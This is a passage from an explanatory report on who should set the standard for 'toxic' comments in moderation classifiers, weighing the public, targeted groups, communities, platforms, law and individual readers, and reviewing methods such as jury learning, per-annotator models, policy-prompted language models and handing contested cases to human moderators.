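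Munzert and colleagues doubt that judgements this inconsistent can serve as a gold standard for automated moderation. Narrow majorities are easy to shift, which weakens the argument that they should settle what counts as toxic as they settle elections. When the introduction to the survey task mentioned civil liberties groups that oppose online censorship, the share of posts on which Americans wanted no action rose by about 7 percentage points, though Germans' answers did not detectably change.

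What counts as toxic also depends on which public the builders sample. For *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling members of a group "filthy animals" who should be punished. Overall, 72 percent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, but support ranged from 56 percent in the United States to 82 percent in France. A platform with users in both countries must either adopt one public's judgements or apply an average that matches neither.

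Minorities can also lose every vote on the matters they understand best. In Chen and Lee's simulation, even a representative pool of moderators left Black and LGB users with less protection than others. Most members of a representative sample would be straight, and many would know Theo's word only as an insult. Munzert and colleagues found that an author's identity made no difference to people's judgements, but they had designed the posts so that no author attacked their own group, so their result can't show how the public would treat Theo.

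Defenders of a representative public could propose replacing quick votes with informed ones. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues for "platform assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that some governments use. An assembly could hear from both Theo and Martin before deciding. This would reduce the majority's ignorance, but gay members would still be a minority when the assembly voted.

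### The people the comment targets

One argument is that the people a comment is about should decide whether it is toxic. Slurs hurt partly because of their history, and the people they have been used against are usually better at telling an attack from a joke. These people are also harmed both when harmless comments are flagged and when toxic ones are missed. *ModelCitizens* found that outsiders make both errors, judged by the targeted group's standards.

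Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested how far members of a group agree about reclaimed slurs. Their 21 annotators each judged posts containing a word that their own community had reclaimed. LGBTQ people judged 100 posts with the f-word, women 100 with the b-word, and Black people 100 with the n-word. For each post, they said whether they would want software to report it as hate speech if the author belonged to their group, and whether they would if the author did not.

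The table shows the annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last two columns give the average gap between Perspective API's score for an attack on someone's identity and the share of annotators who would report the post, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Word | Agreement if author is a member | Agreement if author is an outsider | Perspective's gap if author is a member | Perspective's gap if author is an outsider |
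|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

All these levels of agreement are very low, although the annotators came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers and so were probably more alike than their communities as a whole. The lowest figure may be misleading, since alpha is also low when almost everyone would report almost every post. Both annotators interviewed about the n-word thought only Black people should use it, which fits this explanation.

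Missing context explains some of the other disagreement. Annotators saw only the text, and some posts used the f-word for cigarettes or the b-word for an actual dog. Other differences would probably have remained even with more context. For example, one trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they associated its reclaimed use with gay men who are not trans. Twenty-one people are too few to show how common each view is, but their answers show that a builder can't learn a community's view by asking a few of its members.

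Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to annotators' judgements of outsiders' use of the word than to their judgements of Black authors' use of it. A site that relied on those scores would therefore tend to treat a Black user's reclaimed use of the word as an attack.

These divisions are a serious difficulty for the view that the targeted group should set the rule, because Theo and Martin both belong to that group. A defender can reply that a divided group still knows more than outsiders do. That is a good reason to treat members' experience as the best evidence of harm, but it doesn't give either man authority over the other or the rest of the club.

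Even if members of a group agreed that only they may use a word, someone would have to find out who is a member. Chance and colleagues oppose software that predicts authors' identities, because it would support surveillance. The alternative is to ask people, but then a gay man who has told nobody he is gay might have to come out to a moderator to stop his joke from being removed.

### The community where the comment appears

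One argument for letting each forum define toxicity for itself is that its regulars know its people and history, which an outside annotator can't see. They also live with the results of its rules, and anyone who dislikes those rules can usually go elsewhere. Binns and colleagues accept part of this argument, holding that no classifier can be neutral and that some communities may legitimately want a "safe space" with stricter or looser standards than other places.

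The regulars at the cycling club know that Theo is gay and jokes like this about himself every spring, so they would probably leave the post up. But Martin may have told nobody about the assault, and if so, the regulars agree partly because he has kept silent. A forum can also reach agreement by driving out everyone who objects.

"The community" may in practice mean a few people. Binns and colleagues note that Reddit moderators may appoint themselves, that Wikipedia's gain their powers through a partly democratic process, and that those on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gain theirs through their reputation as users. A classifier trained on moderators' past decisions would also keep enforcing the old norms after the community's members had changed their minds.

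Supporters of community standards can answer much of this by proposing that members elect moderators and that the hosting platform forbid threats everywhere. They can also say that an unhappy member is free to leave, which is reasonable for someone with ten similar forums to choose from, but not for Martin if this is the only cycling club in town.

### The platform and its experts

A company that hosts comments has to answer for them to users, advertisers and courts. It can publish a rule that Theo can read before he posts, and it can train people to apply that rule consistently, as Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed guidelines suggests. Some therefore argue that the company should write the policy with expert help and train labellers to apply it.

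Early research on annotation encouraged interest in using experts. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem found that amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did. The experts were feminist and anti-racist activists, so a sceptic might have expected them to be stricter. The study helped establish that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but the difference can't show which group is right.

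Experts who advise a platform still work under its owner. Northeastern University's *Stakeholders and Values*, a guide to designing moderation systems, points out that owners may want a platform to reflect their own beliefs, whatever the effect on business. Owners can also change the standard quickly. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules on hateful conduct to let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill. It also announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, and rely more on users' reports to find some kinds of rule-breaking.

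Meta presented the changes as "More speech and fewer mistakes", and users had no vote on them. A post calling gay people mentally ill went from forbidden to permitted, although it felt the same to read. Annotators' labels that were correct under the old policy became errors. People who prefer the new rule also have reason to worry, because the company could reverse it just as easily.

One argument for letting a platform's owner define what counts as toxic is that users accept the owner's rules when they join. Khalil (2024), in *Overcoming digital threats to democracy*, objects that users who don't properly understand the terms of service can't freely consent to them. Dividing the owner's power is a better answer. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, recommend that an independent and publicly visible panel of experts draft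 the guidelines and hear appeals in the most controversial cases. Meta's Oversight Board does only part of this, since it rules on individual cases and can recommend new policies but cannot make them.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites evidence that users are more likely to see a removal as fair if they know the guidelines or receive an explanation. An explanation would tell Theo which rule he broke, though he might still think the rule is bad.

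### Law and human rights

One view is that classifiers should look for speech that laws and human-rights treaties forbid. Legislatures have public authority to restrict speech, which annotators, experts and site owners lack. Citizens can see how a law is made and vote to change it, and courts can correct its misuse. Human-rights treaties add standards that apply across borders. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only through law, and only where necessary for a purpose such as protecting other people's rights. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

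The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide to judging incitement, lists six factors: context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of harm. Theo's joke falls far short of incitement by this test, but so does most of what people call toxic. A forum that followed the treaty alone would therefore have to tolerate nearly all rudeness.

National laws forbid more, but they conflict. Munzert and colleagues note that Germany punishes insults as well as incitement, whereas the United States has no hate-speech laws. Laws can also be oppressive. Northeastern University gives the example of Thailand, which forbids criticism of the monarchy. People within a country also disagree. In all ten countries that Theocharis and colleagues surveyed, people who valued protection from harm over free speech were more likely to want the "filthy animals" post removed. The gap between people near opposite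 ends of that scale ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States.

Legislators may do better to regulate how platforms decide than to define toxicity for them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws and allows platforms to forbid lawful speech too. But it places several duties on companies that moderate automatically:

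- They must describe their moderation tools in their terms of service, including any decisions made by algorithms, and enforce those terms with due regard for users' fundamental rights.
- When they remove or restrict a post, they must give its author reasons and disclose whether software found the post or made the decision.
- Online platforms, except those of small companies, must offer a free way to complain. Software alone may not decide the complaint, and qualified staff must supervise the process.
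- All but small companies must publish regular reports on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate.
- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal hate speech and threats to free expression.

On a large platform, these rules would entitle Theo to an explanation and to a complaint process supervised by a person. Martin could also complain if he reported the joke and the platform left it up. But the Act requires platforms to report accuracy without specifying whose labels count as correct.

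### Each reader

People within any group disagree so much that a shared standard will misjudge what many of them find toxic. But a platform can hide a comment from one reader and leave it visible to everyone else. If readers can each have the standard they want without imposing it on others, they seem to have little reason to accept a common one.

Chance and colleagues describe research on personal filters, which let users set their own toxicity threshold or block chosen words. These have improved some users' well-being, but researchers worry that the filters will isolate people in filter bubbles and weaken shared norms. In one study, a participant pointed out that a switch for hiding the n-word would be a problem for African Americans who use it in a reclaimed way. Similarly, a filter for Theo's word would hide both his joke and any post in which he described someone shouting the word at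 him.

A filter also can't protect people from the effect a post has on other readers. If someone posts Martin's address and urges readers to go to his home, hiding the post from Martin puts him in greater danger.

Supporters of individual choice can accept a common minimum for posts like that and let readers decide about the rest. But they would need something other than individual choice to determine that minimum, the default settings Priya will have on her first day, and the scores behind the filter, which depend on somebody's labels.

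### Only threats and unlawful speech

People who would remove only threats and unlawful speech need not be indifferent to abuse. They can make their case like this:

1. Offence is not a workable standard. Decent, well-informed people disagree about the same comment, and a person may disagree with her own answer a month later. A rule against offensive speech is therefore a rule against whatever its enforcers find offensive.
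2. Enforcers make mistakes, and people with little power pay for many of them. Classifiers meant to protect minorities have flagged drag queens, speakers of African American English and people describing racism.
3. Rude and unpopular speech has value. Marginalised groups have used incivility to win freedom and equality, and nobody can argue against views that people have learned to hide.
4. Readers can answer a comment, mute its author or leave, and none of these silences anyone.
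5. Threats are different because they coerce people, however politely the author words them. Unlawful speech is different because a legislature has defined it in public and a court can review the definition.
6. Platforms should therefore remove threats and unlawful speech, and leave the rest to the people in the conversation.

This view has a long history in the United States. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Justice Louis Brandeis, who argued in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech. In 2012, Reddit's chief executive, Yishan Wong, told moderators that the site would not ban legal content, even if its staff found it odious.

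Pradel and colleagues also tested what American users want. In the first of two studies, 5,130 people each read one post and chose a response, from doing nothing to suspending the author's account. Only about 11 percent wanted the platform to remove rude or intolerant posts about LGBTQ people. When the author threatened to punch the next LGBTQ person he saw, nearly 25 percent chose removal and another 27 percent chose suspension.

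These figures support a minimal rule less than they seem to. When the threat was against a Christian truck driver, only about 8 percent chose removal and 6 percent suspension, so a platform that removed every threat would have gone further than most participants wanted. The survey by Theocharis and colleagues offered the same choices, and 56 percent of American respondents wanted removal or suspension. The post they saw was harsher than most of Pradel's, since it called for getting rid of "filthy animals", which is close to a threat. Many people apparently draw the line somewhere between ordinary intolerance and an explicit threat, depending on who is under attack.

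Defenders of a minimal rule argue for limits on anyone's power to remove speech, and their argument would apply even if 90 percent of people wanted Theo's joke removed.

The hardest problem for a minimal rule is speech that silences people without threatening them. If twenty strangers call Martin disgusting every time he posts, he may stop posting, and a count of removed comments won't include what he would have written. Pradel and colleagues warn that a minimal rule could keep marginalised people from taking part freely, and that repeated exposure to milder abuse could make it seem normal.

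The best counterargument is that other remedies can work. Theocharis and colleagues cite field experiments in which replying to hateful posts reduced sectarian hate speech in Lebanon and xenophobic hate speech in Germany. These results support answering hate speech with more speech, but outside an experiment, the people under attack will often have to write the replies.

### Seven decisions about one joke

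The table applies each standard to Theo's post and shows what Theo would be owed as the author, Martin as a reader hurt by the word, and Priya as a bystander.

| Standard | The joke | Theo | Martin | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative public | Depends on whether the sample knows that Theo is gay | An equal say | An equal say | An equal say |
| People targeted | Gay members may split | Judges who know the reclaimed use | Judges who know the history of the word | An explanation, but no vote |
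| Community | Probably stays | Judges who know him | A hearing | A clear account of local norms |
| Platform | Depends on whether the policy on slurs exempts jokes about oneself | A published rule and consistent treatment | The protection that the rule promises | A rule she can read |
| Law | Stays | Reasons and an appeal if a platform removes it | A way to report it | Protection from unlawful speech |
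| Each reader | Stays for some and disappears for others | A chance to reach willing readers | A filter that works | A sensible default |
| Threats and unlawful speech only | Stays | Freedom to joke | Freedom to object or mute | Freedom to ask what he meant |

Several standards would leave the joke up, but for different reasons. Those reasons would matter if a straight member posted the same sentence about Theo a week later. The regulars and many gay members might remove the second post because its author is an outsider. A platform that bans the word outright would remove both posts. Under a minimal rule, which removes only unlawful speech, the outcome would depend on the country. The second post would stay up in the United States, but a German moderator would have to ask whether it was a criminal insult.

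### Which decision-makers do users accept?

Users may reject even a good rule if they don't accept the people or software applying it. Pan and colleagues tested this with 93 American Facebook users, who each saw four decisions about contested posts. The researchers attributed the decisions to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. They also chose at random whether each post stayed up. Participants rated each decision-maker's legitimacy on five questions, covering qualities such as trust and fairness, for a total score between 5 and 25.

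Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, but not reliably higher than contractors. Participants' agreement with the decision mattered more, with each step on a five-point agreement scale adding about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between experts and algorithms. About half of participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but a third called it the least trustworthy.

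Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best, partly because Fan and Zhang had found that people considered "digital juries" of users procedurally fairer than platforms' usual practices. Fan and Zhang's participants served on juries, while Pan's only read a short description of one. Thirty percent of Pan's participants worried that jurors would impose their own views. Serving on a jury might ease that fear.

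Better-designed juries may also win more support. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether content is harmfully misleading. People again preferred experts to ordinary juries, but juries gained support when they were larger, more representative or able to discuss the case. But the preference for experts may be weaker for toxicity, because experts have a stronger claim to judge facts than manners.

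Discussion can make a jury less open to persuasion. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought the same jurors together again under new pseudonyms. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion had hardened the majority's opinion. If most jurors initially found Theo's joke harmless, Martin would have little chance of changing their minds.

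The kind of offence can matter too. Cai and Naderi (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, surveyed 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter. For unlawful posts, the respondents rated punishment as fairer when a company moderated the platform than when users did.

These experiments measure whether people accept a decision-maker, not whether it deserves acceptance. People may also accept experts as judges without wanting them to write the rules. Pan and colleagues deliberately excluded policymaking from their experiment, so their recommendation that experts draft the guidelines goes beyond what they tested.

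The usual way of building a classifier makes it hard to separate reporting harm from setting the standard for what counts as toxic. An annotator who answers "How toxic is this to you?" reports her own experience, but her answer also helps to set the standard that the classifier applies to strangers' comments. Builders who hire different annotators to get better evidence of harm therefore also change who sets the standard, perhaps without meaning to.

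The cycling club could give these roles to different people. Theo and Martin could explain what the word means to them, the members could vote on a rule, and a moderator who can ask Theo what he meant could apply it. The members might believe everything Martin tells them and still vote to allow the joke because they think a ban would be unfair to Theo. They might also trust the moderator to judge individual posts without wanting her to write the rule.

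## Can one system serve people who disagree?

Builders can keep annotators' answers separate instead of merging them before training a classifier. The classifier can then predict how different people would judge a new comment, and someone can decide afterwards whose judgement counts. Before voting on a rule, the cycling club's members could use such a system to see how people like Theo, Martin and Priya would each rate the joke about brunch.

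*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on learning from disagreement. Older methods assumed that every comment had one true label and treated dissent as a sign of an unreliable annotator. Newer ones predict how each annotator or group would answer, or how a whole population would split. Every approach still requires somebody to decide, and some designs give that choice to readers, to whoever writes the policy, or to a human moderator.

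| Design | What the software predicts | What it needs | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per annotator | Each annotator's label | Many labels from each person | Whoever combines the outputs |
| Jury learning | The verdict of a jury with a chosen make-up | Labels and personal details | Whoever picks the jury |
| Target-group prediction | How members of the targeted group would rate a comment | The same, plus examples of targeted groups | The builder who gave that group priority |
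| Personal filter | One score or label for everyone | Each reader's settings | Each reader, but only about their own screen |
| Written policy | Whether a comment breaks the policy | A policy | The policy's author |
| Abstention | A label and how certain it is | Users' views on how bad each error is | A moderator, for the comments handed over |
| Reflexive annotation | Nothing, since it collects reasons | Annotators' time and candour | Whoever interprets the reasons |

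### One output for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) presents a model with a large shared text encoder and a small separate output layer for each annotator. The encoder turns a comment into 768 numbers that represent its wording, and each output layer uses those numbers to predict one annotator's label. Every label in the training data adjusts both the encoder and the output layer of the person who gave it. The model therefore uses everyone's labels to learn how to represent comments, but learns each person's standard mainly from their own labels.

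The researchers tested the new model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of 18 annotators had labeled each post as hate speech or not. To get a single verdict, the researchers took a majority vote of all 18 outputs and compared it with the majority of the post's actual labels. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The new model scored 59.5 out of 100, and an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Eighteen separate models did worst, at 53.5, probably because each had only one person's labels to learn from.

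F1 rose only slightly, but the mix of errors changed more. With separate outputs, 59 percent of flags were correct, up from 50 percent, but the model caught only 60 percent of the hateful posts, down from 69 percent. It missed one post, "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", that everyone who labelled it had called hate speech. Only 44 percent of the outputs classified it that way.

The outputs are more useful for finding comments that people will disagree about. If *t* is the share of outputs that predict "hate speech", then *t*(1 − *t*) measures how much the outputs differ. It is 0 when they are all the same and 0.25 when they split evenly. This measure followed the real annotators' disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty. It averaged 0.049 when the model's prediction matched the annotators' majority label and 0.170 when it did not.

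This design needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators gave about 4,800 each, whereas most of Kumar's participants rated 20 comments. In a second dataset of Reddit comments labeled for emotion, some of the 82 annotators gave fewer than 100 labels, and the separate outputs did better than the ordinary classifier for only two of the six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the separate outputs did better for four, although the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes the shortage of labels per annotator as a key limitation of every method that models individuals.

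The most successful methods get round this by what Xu and Jurgens call partial pooling, which means borrowing information from other people when a person's own labels are few. Suppose that the average annotator calls 30 percent of comments toxic, and that Maria has called four out of five toxic. A simple form of pooling treats the average as if it were 20 extra labels from her:

(4 + 0.3 × 20) / (5 + 20) = 0.40

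Suppose a model estimates how often Maria labels comments "toxic" by adding 20 labels that represent the average annotator, 6 of them "toxic", to her own. After she has labeled 100 comments, 80 of them "toxic", the estimate is (80 + 6) / 120, or about 0.72. The fewer labels the model has from Maria, the closer its estimate is to the average. If that average comes from other women of her age and race, the prediction for a new annotator is close to a stereotype.

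### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a builder choose which people's predicted judgements determine the verdict. Their system works in four steps:

1. It learns from the Kumar survey to predict how each annotator would rate any comment from 0 to 4. Like a service that recommends films, it combines what it knows about the item, the person and the groups the person belongs to. Unlike most such services, it has to work on items that nobody has rated yet.
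2. The builder describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example a Black woman or a conservative.
3. The software randomly picks real annotators who fit these descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median of the 100 averages.

Using the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the verdict. If five juries average 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.5, their mean is 1.2 but their median is 0.9. With a threshold of 1, using the mean would label the comment toxic because of a single jury. The median can't correct an error that affects most of the jurors, such as the model's failure to recognise a slur.

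The allocation of seats can decide the outcome. Suppose that everyone in the targeted group would call a comment toxic and 30 percent of other people would. If the group has *s* of the 12 seats, the expected number of "toxic" votes is

*s* + 0.3(12 − *s*)

With two seats for the group, this gives 5 votes to remove the comment, so it stays, but with six seats it gives 7.8 and the comment is removed. Five seats are just enough for an expected majority, at 7.1 votes. Jury learning can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, so a user could find out how much a removal depended on the choice of jury.

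A builder can also vary the jury's makeup with the comment. The cycling club could reserve six seats for gay annotators whenever a comment contains the f-word. Theo and Martin would both qualify for those seats, so the rule would not settle whose view prevails.

On 5,000 new comments, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual labels was off by 0.81 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling jurors as individuals, which is the designers' main answer to the objection that simulated jurors are stereotypes.

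The objection remains strong for rare combinations of traits. The test data included only 54 Hispanic men with conservative politics, for example, so the model relies more on other people's data to predict their views. The interface does not fill a seat if too few annotators match its description. Some builders avoid the shortage by prompting a language model to answer as an imaginary member of a group, but Xu and Jurgens warn that this can amplify stereotypes and that the results depend heavily on the prompt and the model.

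Gordon and colleagues surveyed 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to test jury learning. The moderators read sample comments from an imaginary platform and composed a jury for it, but the juries were not deployed. In the 16 juries that could be analysed, non-white people's share of seats was 2.9 times their share of the survey's annotators, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times theirs. The juries reversed an ordinary classifier's verdict on 13.6 percent of comments, mostly ones that had divided the original annotators more than usual.

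The make-up of the juries may not explain all of these reversals, because the comparison changed the model as well as the people. Two models would classify some comments differently even if they represented the same annotators. Running jury learning with the survey's original mix of people would separate the two effects. The survey also deliberately sampled contentious comments, so the share of reversals would probably be lower on an ordinary site.

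Someone still has to pick the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a builder could leave out a group that matters or fill the seats with racists. They also acknowledge that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting anyone try out alternatives. In an American court, both sides can challenge the choice of jurors, who then have to talk to one another. Simulated jurors hear no arguments and are based on people who answered a survey about 20 comments. The software can keep generating votes in those people's names long after they have changed their minds.

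### Predicting the targeted group's view

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) remove the need to pick a jury for each comment by always estimating how members of the group it targets would react. Two parts of their system work together to make this estimate. One identifies the targeted group from the comment, and the other predicts how an annotator would rate the comment, using a sentence that describes the annotator's traits and experiences online.

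The software's estimate of the group's average rating was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The software was less reliable at choosing which groups' ratings to estimate. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58 and at least one right group for 81. For the other 19, it would have based its estimate on the wrong people. The 0.59 figure does not include these mistakes, because it compares the predictions with ratings by members of whichever group the software named.

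The system also predicted some groups' views much less accurately than others'. Its error in predicting individual ratings was above 1.24 points for transgender annotators, compared with an average of 0.73 for members of targeted groups. A site that relied on these predictions might therefore misjudge what harms transgender people while appearing to have consulted them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find comments that real members of a group should see, not to replace those members.

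Systems like this depend on personal data that could endanger annotators. In the Kumar survey, more than 91 percent of the distinct sets of answers about traits and experiences belonged to only one person. Anyone who knew enough about an annotator could probably find that person's row in the data and learn their sexual orientation and opinions. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a group that their country persecutes may not be able to identify themselves safely.

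Builders can reduce the privacy risk by collecting less information about annotators. A model given only an annotator's race, the kinds of social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem predicted individual ratings as well as one given all the demographic details. Both were off by 0.79 points. A model given the demographic details and all the survey answers was off by 0.69, so protecting privacy this way makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

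A simpler design uses the targeted group's judgement as the training label. Suvarna and colleagues trained two open language models on *ModelCitizens*, using only the in-group annotators' scores as the correct answers. Existing tools matched those answers for 63.6 percent of posts on average. The smaller of the new models, LlamaCitizen-8B, beat the best existing tool by 5.5 percent, and by 9 percent on posts with a conversation around them. Part of that gain probably came from training on similar posts, since the test posts were from the same collection. This design also hides disagreement within the group, because each post gets a single in-group label.

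### Filters that readers choose

Kumar and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of personal model, which kept Perspective's scores unchanged and gave each survey participant a separate threshold. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 68 percent, which they report as an 86 percent gain.

That gain looks large partly because the starting point was low. The shared threshold was right 37 percent of the time, and reversing every verdict would have raised that to 63 percent. Kumar and colleagues had chosen the threshold to maximise F1, a score that can rise when a classifier catches more unwanted comments, even if it also raises many false alarms. In a sample full of borderline comments, the resulting threshold flagged most of them. The researchers also seem to have chosen each personal threshold and measured its accuracy on the same 20 or so ratings, which would make the thresholds look more accurate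 than they would be on new comments.

Giving each participant their own threshold improved accuracy for 71.5 percent of them. For 21.6 percent, the best threshold was zero, which flags everything. Giving each demographic group its own threshold helped much less. Setting thresholds by age raised accuracy by about a fifth, while setting them by politics or LGBTQ+ status did not raise it.

A threshold can make a filter stricter or more lenient, but it can't change how the classifier ranks comments. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although none of the comment's five raters found it toxic at all. A reader who enjoys swearing but hates insults would have to raise the threshold above 0.83 to see that compliment, and would then also see every insult with a lower score.

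Letting readers choose among standards can avoid this problem. Since 2024, Bluesky users have been able to subscribe to labelling services run by other people. For each label, they can hide the posts, put them behind a warning or see them as normal. Martin could subscribe to a service that labels every use of the f-word, and Theo could choose one run by people who know its reclaimed meaning.

Such a filter works only on labelled posts. At Bluesky's own moderation service, staff apply the labels "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", and software applies most of the others. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, researchers collected 1,000 posts that the service had not labelled but that closely resembled posts it had. They judged that about 35 percent broke Bluesky's policy.

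Even a perfect filter would change only what Martin sees. If a member posts that gay men can't be trusted in the changing room, the rest of the club will still read it, so readers' filters need to be combined with a minimum standard that applies to everyone.

### Putting the rule in the prompt

A language model can apply a community's written rule without first learning from its members' labels. Builders supply the rule in different ways. ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a comment and a policy and uses the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" as answers to calculate the probability that the comment breaks the policy. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, sorts text into 14 hazard categories defined by an industry and academic group, including hate that "demeans or dehumanizes people". *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard,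 a pair of downloadable models, as built to classify content by a supplied policy. In the *SafePyramid* (2026) tests, these models received the policy in the developer message and the conversation to judge in the user message.

Whoever writes the prompt controls the definition of toxicity only if the model follows it. The Bluesky study tested this with the network's policy, which is about 3,000 words long. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, scored 0.52. Only about 27 of these posts broke the policy, so a few decisions could change the scores noticeably.

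When the models had only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, they flagged far more posts than people did. Adding each rule's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. Showing Gemini earlier decisions instead of rules worked almost as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost about three times as much. This approach could suit a forum whose moderators have made years of decisions but have never written down their reasons.

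A company's safety model may be worse than a general model at following someone else's policy. A version of Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Training it on one list of hazards seems to have made it less responsive to a different one.

The wording of a site's rule also affects how closely a model's ratings match people's. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, had four small open models rate the toxicity of a shopping chatbot's replies. With a short definition, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with human ratings less than chance would predict (alpha = −0.40). With the full guidelines that the human annotators had used, its alpha rose to 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B improved from −0.54 to 0.64, partly because it had been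 using the five-point scale backwards. A forum operator who writes a one-sentence rule and never compares the model's ratings with people's could miss even a reversed scale.

Most of Bluesky's rules resemble those of other platforms, so a model could do fairly well by relying on its training. Policies that depart from common practice are a harder test. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested chatbots on companies' unusual rules for what the bots may say. A standard moderation model classified nearly all the forbidden requests as safe because they involved no violence or abuse. Counting borderline cases, GPT-4o broke the company's policy in 37.6 percent of its replies without the policy in its prompt and 1.2 percent with it. This is encouraging, but following a rule in one's own replies is a different task from judging whether someone else's comment breaks it.

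A rule that permits reclaimed slurs is closer to what Theo would want. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems, most of them from 2024, on the 300 posts with slurs from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. Four were specialised moderation models and four were general models. None of the eight reliably agreed with the community members who had judged the posts, and all did worst on language that Black people had reclaimed.

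The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions affected only systems that take their policy from the prompt, and changed their explanations more than their decisions. An operator reading these explanations could therefore believe that a model was applying the new rule when its decisions had barely changed. Newer models may do better, but no model can determine from Theo's sentence alone that he is gay.

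### Handing contested comments to people

A classifier can pass a comment to a moderator instead of deciding itself. The site must then choose how uncertain the classifier should be before it does so. Lammerts (2022), in *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection*, proposed basing that threshold on how users value each outcome. In a survey of 160 people, he presented 40 cases in which a platform handled a post correctly, handled it wrongly or left it to a moderator. Participants could answer with numbers of any size, so they could say that one mistake was ten times as bad as another.

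A simplified version shows how such answers set the threshold. Let *V* be the value of a correct decision, *W* the harm of a wrong one, *R* the cost of handing a comment over, and *c* the probability that the classifier is right. The classifier should decide for itself when *cV* − (1 − *c*)*W* is greater than −*R*, which means when

*c* > (*W* − *R*) / (*V* + *W*)

If *V* is 10, *W* is 30 and *R* is 2, the classifier should decide only when it is at least 70 percent sure. If users consider mistakes twice as harmful (*W* is 60), the threshold rises to about 83 percent and more comments go to moderators. Lammerts also assigned separate values to wrongful removals and missed hate speech, so a site could match the views of a community that considers one much worse than the other.

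A classifier with only two possible verdicts always has at least 50 percent confidence in the one it chooses, so, by the formula, handing comments over increases total value only if *W* is greater than *V* + 2*R*. Lammerts' participants approved of correct decisions more strongly than they disapproved of wrong ones, which on its own favours letting the classifier decide. Handing some comments over still increased the total value of several classifiers, perhaps because they were right less often than their confidence scores implied. Lammerts also found that the most accurate classifier was not always the most valuable to users.

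An ordinary confidence score might not reveal disagreement among readers, since a model could be almost certain that half of them would call Theo's joke toxic. The model in *Dealing with Disagreements* is more useful here because it predicts each annotator's label, so a site could send any comment with nearly evenly split predictions for human review. The site would also need to review comments on which only a few annotators dissent, if those dissenters all belong to the group under attack.

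When the classifier passes a comment to a moderator, people still disagree about whether it is toxic. She can read the thread and ask Theo what he meant, which settles some cases. For the rest, she needs a rule, or she has to use her own standard. If the site trains its next classifier on her decisions, it will apply that standard to comments she never saw.

### Asking annotators how they reached a label

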